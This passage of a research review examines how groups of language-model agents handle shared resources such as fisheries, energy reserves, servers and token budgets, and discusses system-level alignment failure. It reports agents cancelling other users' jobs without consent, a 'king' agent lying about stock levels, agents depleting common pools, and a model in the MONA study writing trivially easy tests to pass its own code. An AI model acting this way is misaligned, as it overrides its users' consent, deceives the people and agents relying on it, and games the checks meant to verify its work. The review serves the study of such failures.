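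A healthy lake could still have fed four agents, since each needed 7 units a round. The agents proposed many removals in this setting but almost never approved them. Of 118 bills that named the members to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two, which is more than a healthy lake required. Only one of those 91 passed. The members facing removal voted in favour 6 percent of the time, and the others 18 percent. The bill that passed removed four members, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. The group that passed it was the only one to avoid starvation.

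The way a law appeared on the ballot also strongly affected whether models approved it. In a separate test, models voted on versions of one removal law. Only 8 percent approved when the summary named the member who would be removed immediately. When the removal would come in a later round and the summary named nobody, 55 percent approved. Most voters in the second case had noticed the removal, since they mentioned it in their reasons.

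When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every removal bill took effect, but only 15 percent of groups avoided starvation. Starting the treasury with 100 units helped more, and 11 groups (27.5 percent) avoided starvation. In ten of these, all five members survived and stayed in the group.

The treasury was large enough to save far more groups than that. If the agents had kept the lake at capacity, the lake would never have fallen short of their needs by more than 7 units a round, or 84 units over the run. Most groups could have fed everyone and still failed, so scarcity alone wasn't the cause.

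The energy households have an easier choice than the fishers because they can spread a shortage evenly, each giving up a little every night. A fisher with no savings who catches less than 7 units is permanently out of the game. So although lawmaking failed in the harshest fishery, enforced rules might still protect the energy reserve.

### Unequal power

Groups that preserve a resource as equals may lose it when one member gets more power, as many did under Borah's "king". Borah also tested a "boss", who, like the king, acts last and sees what the others took, but has the same $30 limit as everyone else. GPT-5's groups never lasted all 12 rounds under a king, but did in every run with a boss. Apart from their titles, the two roles differ only in the limit, so a cap on the most powerful agent was enough to protect these groups. The cap didn't protect GPT-4o-mini's groups, which survived every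 run as equals but none with a boss.

The most destructive version let the king lie to the others about how much of the resource was left. Across eleven models, the survival rate was 87 percent lower than in groups of equals. Being able to spot the lie didn't help much. o4-mini judged every such announcement correctly in a written test, but its groups in this version lasted only 1.2 rounds on average.

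## Shared computing budgets and other working systems

Language-model agents also mismanage resources that working agents share in practice, such as processor time and token budgets. Few of these resources renew themselves like a fishery. A server regains its full capacity as soon as a rush ends, while a token budget only shrinks. Overuse therefore has different consequences in each case and calls for different remedies.

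### One server and five services

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server that could supply 20 teraflops of computing power a round. Each agent ran a different service (image, text, video, code or voice) and requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. The more it received, the better its output. If the requests totaled 20 teraflops or less, every agent got what it requested. If they totaled more, the server multiplied each request by (20/X)², where X was the total requested.

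Because the fraction is squared, an overloaded server delivers a total of only 400/X teraflops. Requests totaling 25 teraflops yield 16, and requests totaling 40 yield 10, half of what the server could have supplied.

Even so, an agent that cares only about its own output should always request 8. If the other four request 4 each, it gets 4 by requesting 4 and 5.6 by requesting 8. If the others request 8 each, it gets 1.2 by requesting 4 and 2 by requesting 8. When all five reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if they all requested 4. A patient energy household might hold back to protect its own later supply, but patience alone gives these agents no reason to request less, because the server starts every round with the full 20.

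Huang and colleagues compared three prompts. One put the agent's own output first and avoiding overload second, one reversed the order, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The agents overloaded the server under all three. The loss was smaller when the prompt put the system first or left the goals unranked. They measured the severity of overloads, not their frequency, and ran only three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt.

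The agents received a report on allocations and losses after each round, but some still refused to ask for less and counted on others to do it. Selfish goals can't fully explain this, because the overload persisted even when avoiding it was the main goal. Five requests for 4 teraflops each would have prevented the overload. Perhaps an equal split seemed wrong to agents with different jobs, since video usually needs more computing than text.

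Huang and colleagues' result is congestion, though they call it a "tragedy of the commons". Johnson's capacity game and the overloaded online service that Willis and colleagues describe are also examples of congestion.

### A token budget that runs out overnight

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests what happens when people with different goals each send their own agent to a shared resource, and compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. In most teams the agents could message each other, but some teams were silent. The experiments used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every setting included all five models.

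In the setting closest to a common pool, between 4 and 16 researchers share a token budget for jobs that run overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervened, they would use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. The typical job would be only a third finished by then, and the group would have almost no results.

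These users' needs conflict less than their requests do. Nadia's jobs will provide evidence for an executive review on Monday, and Viktor's are for a paper, although his later runs matter less. Omar tells his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary, and Rosa is happy to wait until Friday. If Omar dropped his jobs and Rosa waited, the budget would cover all 40 of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's ten. But each agent initially knows only its own user's request, so someone has to ask what the other users need.

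The table shows how the two Claude models did in three of the four settings. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving another patient stranded.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
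|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time on test machines | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Silent teams reached only 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5 on the token budget. Messages therefore helped a great deal there, but they closed less than half of the gap to the coordinator.

Many agents failed by doing nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. In Willis and colleagues' harvesting game, large groups did badly because too many users took too much. An idle agent has the same effect here, because its user's jobs keep using tokens.

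The rules let anyone cancel anyone's job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't, presumably because it left enough tokens for some of the remaining jobs to finish, but the users whose jobs were stopped still lost them.

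Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own worked better. It raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points at every team size, whether the leader controlled the jobs or only gave advice. Leaders also told to rank jobs strictly by value outscored the coordinator in groups of four and eight. This comparison favors the leaders, because they were told not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

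### Merges, appointments and group orders

In a second setting, four programmers each want to merge a fix into shared code before a release, but there isn't enough time on the shared test machines for all four fixes. In one scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes and the deadline is in 105, so the best plan drops one. The teams rarely handled the most valuable fixes first. Teams using either Claude model reached 97 percent when a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader ruled out the last fix in that order at the start. Opus 5 did about as well without the leader once its agents knew the order.

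The clinic results make it harder to blame failures on a lack of communication. In directly comparable runs, Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time and its messaging teams 69.5 percent, though silent agents could still read shared patient notes. The agents often had the facts they needed but booked a later day, or offered an alternative, rather than move a routine appointment. They did better when told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard from relatives and finish the booking before the call ended. These instructions raised success to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators' rates.

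In the last setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had ordered before reading it. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply trying again fixed 45.5 percent. Letting only a leader place the order barely helped.

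So no single fix worked everywhere. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the coordinator's advantage, because the coordinator also sees every request at once and never has to wait for a reply.

### Crawlers and coding agents

Automated systems already put a heavy load on shared services outside the laboratory. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes the load on git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel. Programs that collect training data for AI models request its pages one at a time, and Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2 percent of the traffic is legitimate. Of the site's 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 do nothing but prepare pages for these crawlers.

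Most of this work is unnecessary. Anyone can copy the kernel's entire history with one command, but the crawlers fetch each of its 1.48 million changes as a separate web page, then fetch them again from about 922 near-identical copies. The site usually remains fast. Ryabitsev says outages tend to come from badly designed build systems, which may download the same code from 20 machines at once.

Language models are the reason for this traffic, but Ryabitsev doesn't describe them as making the decisions. Crawlers are programs that follow links, so the case shows the load their operators are willing to impose on a free service, not how a language-model agent treats a shared limit.

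Language-model agents generate much of the load at GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its chief technology officer blamed months of poor reliability on unexpectedly heavy use by agents, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. In August, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) linked another outage to a new peak in traffic.

Heavy use wasn't the only cause of the outages. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026) recounts that one outage in February began after engineers shortened a cache's refresh interval from 12 hours to 2. People also decide how many coding agents to run, even though the agents decide what to submit. The outages are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would hold back if it knew the service was overloaded.

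Unlike fishermen, GitHub can also build more of the resource. It began a tenfold expansion in October 2025, and by February it had concluded it needed to prepare for thirty times its current scale, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

### What carries over from renewable reserves

| | Stock that can be ruined | Budget spent once | Capacity that recovers at once |
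|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Energy reserve, GovSim's lake | Overnight tokens, test time before a release | Huang and colleagues' server, git.kernel.org |
| Cost of overuse | Less renewal later, sometimes for good | Unfinished work and nothing left | Poor service until demand falls |
| What users must settle | How much to leave | Whose work to drop | How much to request at once |
| Effect of cutting back late | Slow recovery, if any | Saves only what remains | Immediate recovery |

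In all three cases, users have little to compete over while there is enough for everyone, so a test with plentiful resources reveals little about behaviour under scarcity. Agents can fail even when they know the limit, as Llama-3-70B did in GovSim and Huang and colleagues' agents did on the shared server.

The findings about patience apply less well to a shared server. Overusing the energy reserve causes harm many rounds later, but overloading a server slows it down in the same round. Patience matters on the server only if agents adjust to one another's past requests, because then an agent that holds back now can lead others to hold back later.

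Equal restraint also works poorly for a shared computing budget. Four identical households can preserve their reserve by each giving up the same amount, but if the four researchers all slowed their jobs equally, every job might miss the deadline. They need to finish some jobs and abandon others, which requires knowing whose work matters most.

Even a service that recovers at once can suffer lasting losses if its owners lose patience. The administrators of git.kernel.org are switching off features that take a lot of computing power, so ordinary visitors lose them too.

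### Quotas and prices

A quota of 4 teraflops per agent solves the server problem because the total can never exceed 20, whatever the agents' goals. But capacity sits idle when one service needs less than its share.

Quotas are harder to set for the other two types. A safe quota for a renewable reserve has to fall when the reserve does. For the overnight budget, an equal quota would give each of the four researchers 25 million tokens. Nadia could finish 13 of her 40 jobs, Omar 13 of his and Viktor 4, but Rosa couldn't complete her 90-million-token build. This is far better than letting every job run until the budget runs out, but much of the budget would go to work that its owners had offered to postpone.

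Prices let users show how much they want something. In one game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's fixed capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it, so the agents can't overload the network however selfish they are.

Agents bidding for shares of a network can still overpay. If two agents each value the whole network at 2, selfish bidding settles at 0.5 each, and both make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the network but makes a profit of 0.9. The agents reached low bids without exchanging messages, but only after a prompt explained the advantage and advised them to punish high bidders. Larger groups also had to see individual bids, not just the total. This restraint moves money from the network's operator to the bidders without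 conserving any of the resource.

Ryabitsev's site tried requiring visitors' browsers to solve a small mathematical puzzle before they could see a page. This takes very little computation for one reader but a lot over millions of requests. The crawlers stopped for a few months, then began solving the puzzles. A harder version held them off for a few more months but made readers' phones uncomfortably warm. A third of the roughly 6 million daily requests for code changes now get through by solving the puzzle. The puzzles were too easy to deter crawler operators who value the data highly, and making them even harder would hurt readers as well.

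A price can also discourage useful cooperation. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents queue for a processor with 20 cheap hours, and each has a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. An agent that finishes a stage can move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and both finish their jobs, while the second never finished. With an $80 fee, their alliance broke down early and only the first agent finished.

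The fee cut the number of completed jobs from two to one, though Huang and colleagues count it as an improvement because it led to fewer cases of monopoly. The 20 hours at the lower price are only enough for two complete jobs, and no agent can afford a stage at the later, higher price. Without any queue-jumping, all three agents would complete their first stage in 18 hours, leaving too little time for anyone's second. The free alliance was unfair to the second agent, but it completed as many jobs as the budget allowed.

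## What such an experiment says about alignment

An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people responsible for it intend. Developers mostly check this for one model at a time, often one answer at a time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that such checks would miss what went wrong with the energy reserve. An agent that is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short at night and requests 2.75 seems to be doing its job, yet four agents doing this can empty the reserve. Researchers should therefore also measure how the shared resource changes over time. The Cooperative AI Foundation also argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations don't measure how groups of agents behave.

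Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a system-level alignment failure, which they define as avoidable harm that results when individually harmless actions combine through a shared environment.

The low reserve did harm only later, when households had to buy power or do without it. If the runs had stopped after 12 rounds, the reserve would have been falling but few households would have gone short.

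The social-planner benchmark is the evidence that overdraw was avoidable. It shows that one decision-maker controlling all four households could have kept the reserve healthy, but not that four separate agents could have. Each agent could have requested at most a quarter of the expected renewal, but that rule works only if all or nearly all of them follow it.

### How harmless each request was

"Harmless" is too strong a word. Suppose ρ is 1.2 and all four households follow the simple rule, except that one switches off an extra kilowatt-hour in round 5. Under the study's equations, including wear, the reserve then supplies about 5.9 kilowatt-hours more in rounds 14 and 15. The saved energy increases renewal in nearly every round in between, and by more as the reserve falls.

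A request in round 5 looks ordinary, but its last kilowatt-hour leaves the group with almost six fewer later on. A reviewer could work this out from a single decision, given the growth formula and a good guess about the other households. Without that information, the reviewer would have to watch the reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the depletion. They also argue, plausibly, that reviewers would miss it, but they didn't test this.

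Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. In one study he cites, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team out of agents with different roles. These teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on this point shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, and the energy experiment doesn't show this either.

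### Were the agents only obeying?

The prompt told each agent to look after its own supply. If the agents drained the reserve while doing that, they arguably did as they were told, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instruction.

Großmann argues that a bad outcome can't by itself show that a system was misaligned, because people can describe almost any harm as unintended once it has happened. A fair test compares the outcome with a target fixed in advance. Each agent's prompt set such a target, which was to keep its household supplied for the whole run and to limit both grid purchases and curtailment.

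By that standard the agents did badly, since households' total energy shortfall over the run is far larger when the group overdraws than when it shows restraint. Overdrawing defeated the aim the agents were given, so following instructions isn't enough to excuse it.

This reply compares whole groups, but an agent controls only one household. A cut of 1 kilowatt-hour in round 5 brings back 5.9, of which three quarters go to the other households. The household that made the cut gets about 1.5, which is more than it gave up, so a small cut leaves that household better off even if nobody else ever holds back. Over 24 rounds, a small cut is slightly better for the household than taking everything or saving the whole reserve alone, the two plans compared earlier. An obedient agent that understood the reserve would have made at least that cut.

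Several things limit this conclusion:

- The cut has to come early. A household that waits until round 12 to give up its kilowatt-hour gets back only a little over half of one.
- The run has to last. If it stops after round 14, the household that made the cut in round 5 has recovered only 0.4. An agent that doesn't know the length might suppose that every round has a 5 percent chance of being the last, which has the same effect as a γ of 0.95. Its expected return is then 0.9 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than it gave up.
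- The others may already be holding back, in which case a household can curtail nothing without losing anything in 24 rounds.

The agents also had a misleading description of how the resource renews, so they could hardly have made this calculation. An agent that pursues the right goal badly has planned poorly or lacked good information, and it isn't obvious that this should count as misalignment.

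The label makes more sense for the system as a whole, but only if someone had an intention for the whole. If a utility company deployed all four agents to keep the neighbourhood supplied, the system failed to do what its operator wanted. If four owners each wanted only their own household supplied, the system violated no common intention, although all four would still have reason to complain. The definition doesn't refer to intentions, so it would also cover a badly planned road network.

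### Coordination failure or conflict of interests

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the depletion as a coordination failure, meaning that independent choices led to an avoidable harm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use narrower categories, based on what the agents want:

- Miscoordination is a failure among agents that have the same goal.
- Conflict is a failure among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. It includes any result that could be improved for some agents without making another worse off.
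- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price fixing.

In one example of miscoordination, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned American driving rules and pulled over to the right, while the other had learned Indian rules and pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

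Hammond and colleagues count agents as having the same goal only if they rank all the possible outcomes identically. The four households' goals are symmetric, since each wants power for itself, but they aren't the same, because each household would rather another household cut its use. The drained reserve is therefore a case of conflict in Hammond and colleagues' classification, and they list the depletion of a common natural resource as an example.

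Whether overdrawing the reserve counts as miscoordination or conflict affects what might fix it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Conflict may get worse, because more capable agents can also pursue their own interests more effectively.

Even when agents have different goals, depletion isn't always the self-interested choice. The open-access benchmark shows when it is. At a γ of 0.95, purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve, so the agents' incentives aren't the obstacle to preserving it, and better planning or a shared expectation of restraint might be enough. At 0.90, such users would drain it, so somebody has to change the incentives, for example with enforced limits.

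The reserve seems to have some of both problems. A household gains from a small early cut when the others take everything, but it gains from taking everything when the others hold back. Each household wants the reserve saved but would prefer that others save it.

Hammond and colleagues also set aside failures that occur because agents are incompetent or vulnerable. If the models misjudged how the resource renews or answered out of habit, their failure is of this kind, whatever the incentives were.

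### How far the result can be trusted

All 180 runs used one prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly change agents' behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open models in five social experiments, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Changing what the agents were told, such as giving them a different persona or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71. But listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, although the payoffs stayed the same.

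*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It uses a game in which a player can end play by taking 75 percent of a resource or pass the decision to the other player. Models played differently, but each one's default behaviour remained stable across versions of the game and types of prompt. GPT-5.4-Nano took the resource almost every time it could, while GPT-5.1 always passed if the game would otherwise end in an equal split.

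In the energy experiment, the prompt's wording is more likely to affect how far the reserve falls than where problems begin, because the arithmetic of renewal alone can produce the threshold near a ρ of 1. A prompt that described renewal correctly, or didn't ask agents to limit curtailment, might produce much smaller gaps above that threshold.

The choice of models also limits what the experiment can show. Two of the three are small and fast, and stronger models might plan better or exploit one another more skilfully. Each group also consisted of identical copies, which probably share the same blind spots. Copies that knew they were identical might have an advantage, since each could expect the others to match its restraint. Hammond and colleagues also describe this argument.

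The agents also had no record of earlier rounds, so their failure is weak evidence of how an agent that keeps a log would behave, and most working systems could keep one.

Another weakness of the benchmarks, besides the fixed fractions, is that their users plan for an endless future, while the agents played 24 rounds. At a γ of 0.95, about 29 percent of the total weight falls on rounds after the 24th, compared with 8 percent at 0.90. The patient users therefore conserve partly for rounds that the agents never reached. That is defensible when the length is hidden, but it means that the calculated users and the agents faced somewhat different problems.

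The choice of weights, 1 for a kilowatt-hour from the grid and ½ for a curtailed one, can reverse the answer. With γ at 0.95, the household that gives up a kilowatt-hour in round 5 loses 0.5 and later avoids a loss of 0.9 if it would have bought the missing power. If it would have curtailed instead, it avoids a loss of only 0.45, and the cut leaves it worse off. The agents never saw these weights, so they could not tell which trade the researchers would regard as sensible.

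A smaller technical issue affects the open-access gaps between the two extremes. The equilibrium is a mixture of policies, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues average the users' choices over that mixture before running the reserve once. Because renewal isn't linear, the resulting gap can differ from the average gap over many runs with users drawn from the mixture.

### Recognising a textbook dilemma

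The tragedy of the commons is a textbook example, and the models' training data almost certainly included it. A model might recognise the scenario and repeat the lesson of restraint, or suspect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report checking for either possibility.

Bin Tareaf tested language models for memorised behaviour by changing the payoffs of well-known experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Of the 12 models, only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the test trained for reasoning, set its minimum acceptable offer correctly.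 Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 points or less but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were repeating the memorised human pattern instead of applying the new payoffs.

In the energy experiment, recognizing the scenario probably pushed the models toward conserving, since that is the usual moral, yet the main finding was that they drained the reserve. Recognition is a bigger worry when results look good, because a group that preserves a resource may have worked out what to do or may be repeating a lesson that happens to fit.

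### Short horizons and shared costs

One proposal for making a single AI system safer is to train it to be short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system learns a sequence of actions that earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the later rewards it leads to. Under MONA, training an action counts only

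immediate reward + an overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Mathematically, this resembles setting γ to zero and having the overseer supply the foresight.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs scored well on these but badly on proper tests. Under MONA, the model's measured score was lower but its programs were better, because training did not reward it for writing tests that its program could easily pass.

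Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that short-sightedness may stop one agent from carrying out a long scheme, but can also lead agents to ruin a resource they all depend on. Training that makes each agent safer could leave future harm to the group unaccounted for.

This is an argument by analogy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't train any agents. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on single agents, and their language-model tasks had only two steps. Nobody has measured how a group of MONA-trained agents treats a shared reserve.

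The tension also depends on what the overseer approves. When an agent draws an extra kilowatt-hour in round 5, its own household later loses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours and the whole neighbourhood loses 5.9. An overseer working for the household would take the 1.5 into account, while one working for the neighbourhood would take in the full 5.9. An agent trained in the ordinary way to maximise its own long-run supply would, at best, account for the 1.5. Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore doesn't make it consider its neighbours' losses, but an overseer can consider them even if the agent is trained on a short horizon.

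The harder problem is that the overseer has to predict the damage. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on what happens after an action, and in one of their tests reward hacking returned when they based approval on simulated outcomes. People predict renewable stocks poorly, as Moxnes's reindeer experiment showed. An overseer who expected a half-empty reserve to refill quickly would approve the same requests that drained this one. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

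### A stronger test

A better experiment could keep the same reserve, at a ρ of 1.0 and 1.2, and change the following:

| Feature | Energy experiment | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Control without sharing | None | One household with its own reserve, a quarter of the size |
| Wording | One prompt, with a misleading account of renewal | Correct and misleading accounts, several cover stories, actions listed in different orders |
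| Payoffs | Agents don't know the weights | The prompt states that grid power counts twice as much as curtailment |
| Group | Four copies | Four copies, told or not told that they are copies, and mixed groups |
| History | None | None, past reserve levels, or past levels and everyone's draws |
| Length | 24 rounds, hidden | Hidden, known to be 24, or a stated 5 percent chance of ending after each round |
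| Comparison | Calculated users with fixed fractions | The simple rule, and calculated users that can respond to the reserve |
| Measure of harm | Grid purchases, without curtailment | Purchases and curtailment |

Telling the agents that each round has a 5% chance of being the last would remove much of the argument about how patient they should be. Runs would last 20 rounds on average, and an agent that valued every round equally would have to act as if its discount factor γ were 0.95. The researchers could then calculate the best policy for the problem the agents face. The version with a known length needs its own calculation, because no agent has a reason to leave energy in the reserve on the final night.

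Groups that mix different models matter because a result from one model may not apply to another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between providers and between generations of models. Testing one greedy model with three restrained ones would also show whether the restrained models take less to compensate or abandon their restraint.

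One version of the experiment should make conservation pointless, to detect memorised behaviour. The reserve could receive a fixed 9 kilowatt-hours each morning and lose whatever is left each night. A model responding to these rules would request enough to cover its full shortfall, while one repeating the memorised lesson of the tragedy of the commons would still request less.

Some of these changes should be tested together. A history of the reserve, for example, may help only an agent that has a correct account of renewal. Crossing solo and group play with two accounts of renewal, history or no history, and three kinds of run length gives 24 combinations. At a ρ of 1.2, running each combination ten times with each of three models would take about 43,000 decisions, two and a half times as many as the original experiment. If the results varied as much as GPT's did, ten runs would be enough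 to reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 in the reserve gap. The mixed groups, cover stories and remaining variations could be added on a smaller scale.

The researchers should show reviewers single decisions from these runs, without the rest of the run, and ask which are harmful. The case for a system-level alignment failure would be much stronger if reviewers judged the decisions harmless, solo agents preserved their own reserves, and groups of the same agents drained the shared one despite knowing the rules, payoffs and odds of continuing. If the solo agents also drained their reserves, the models' planning would be the first thing to fix.
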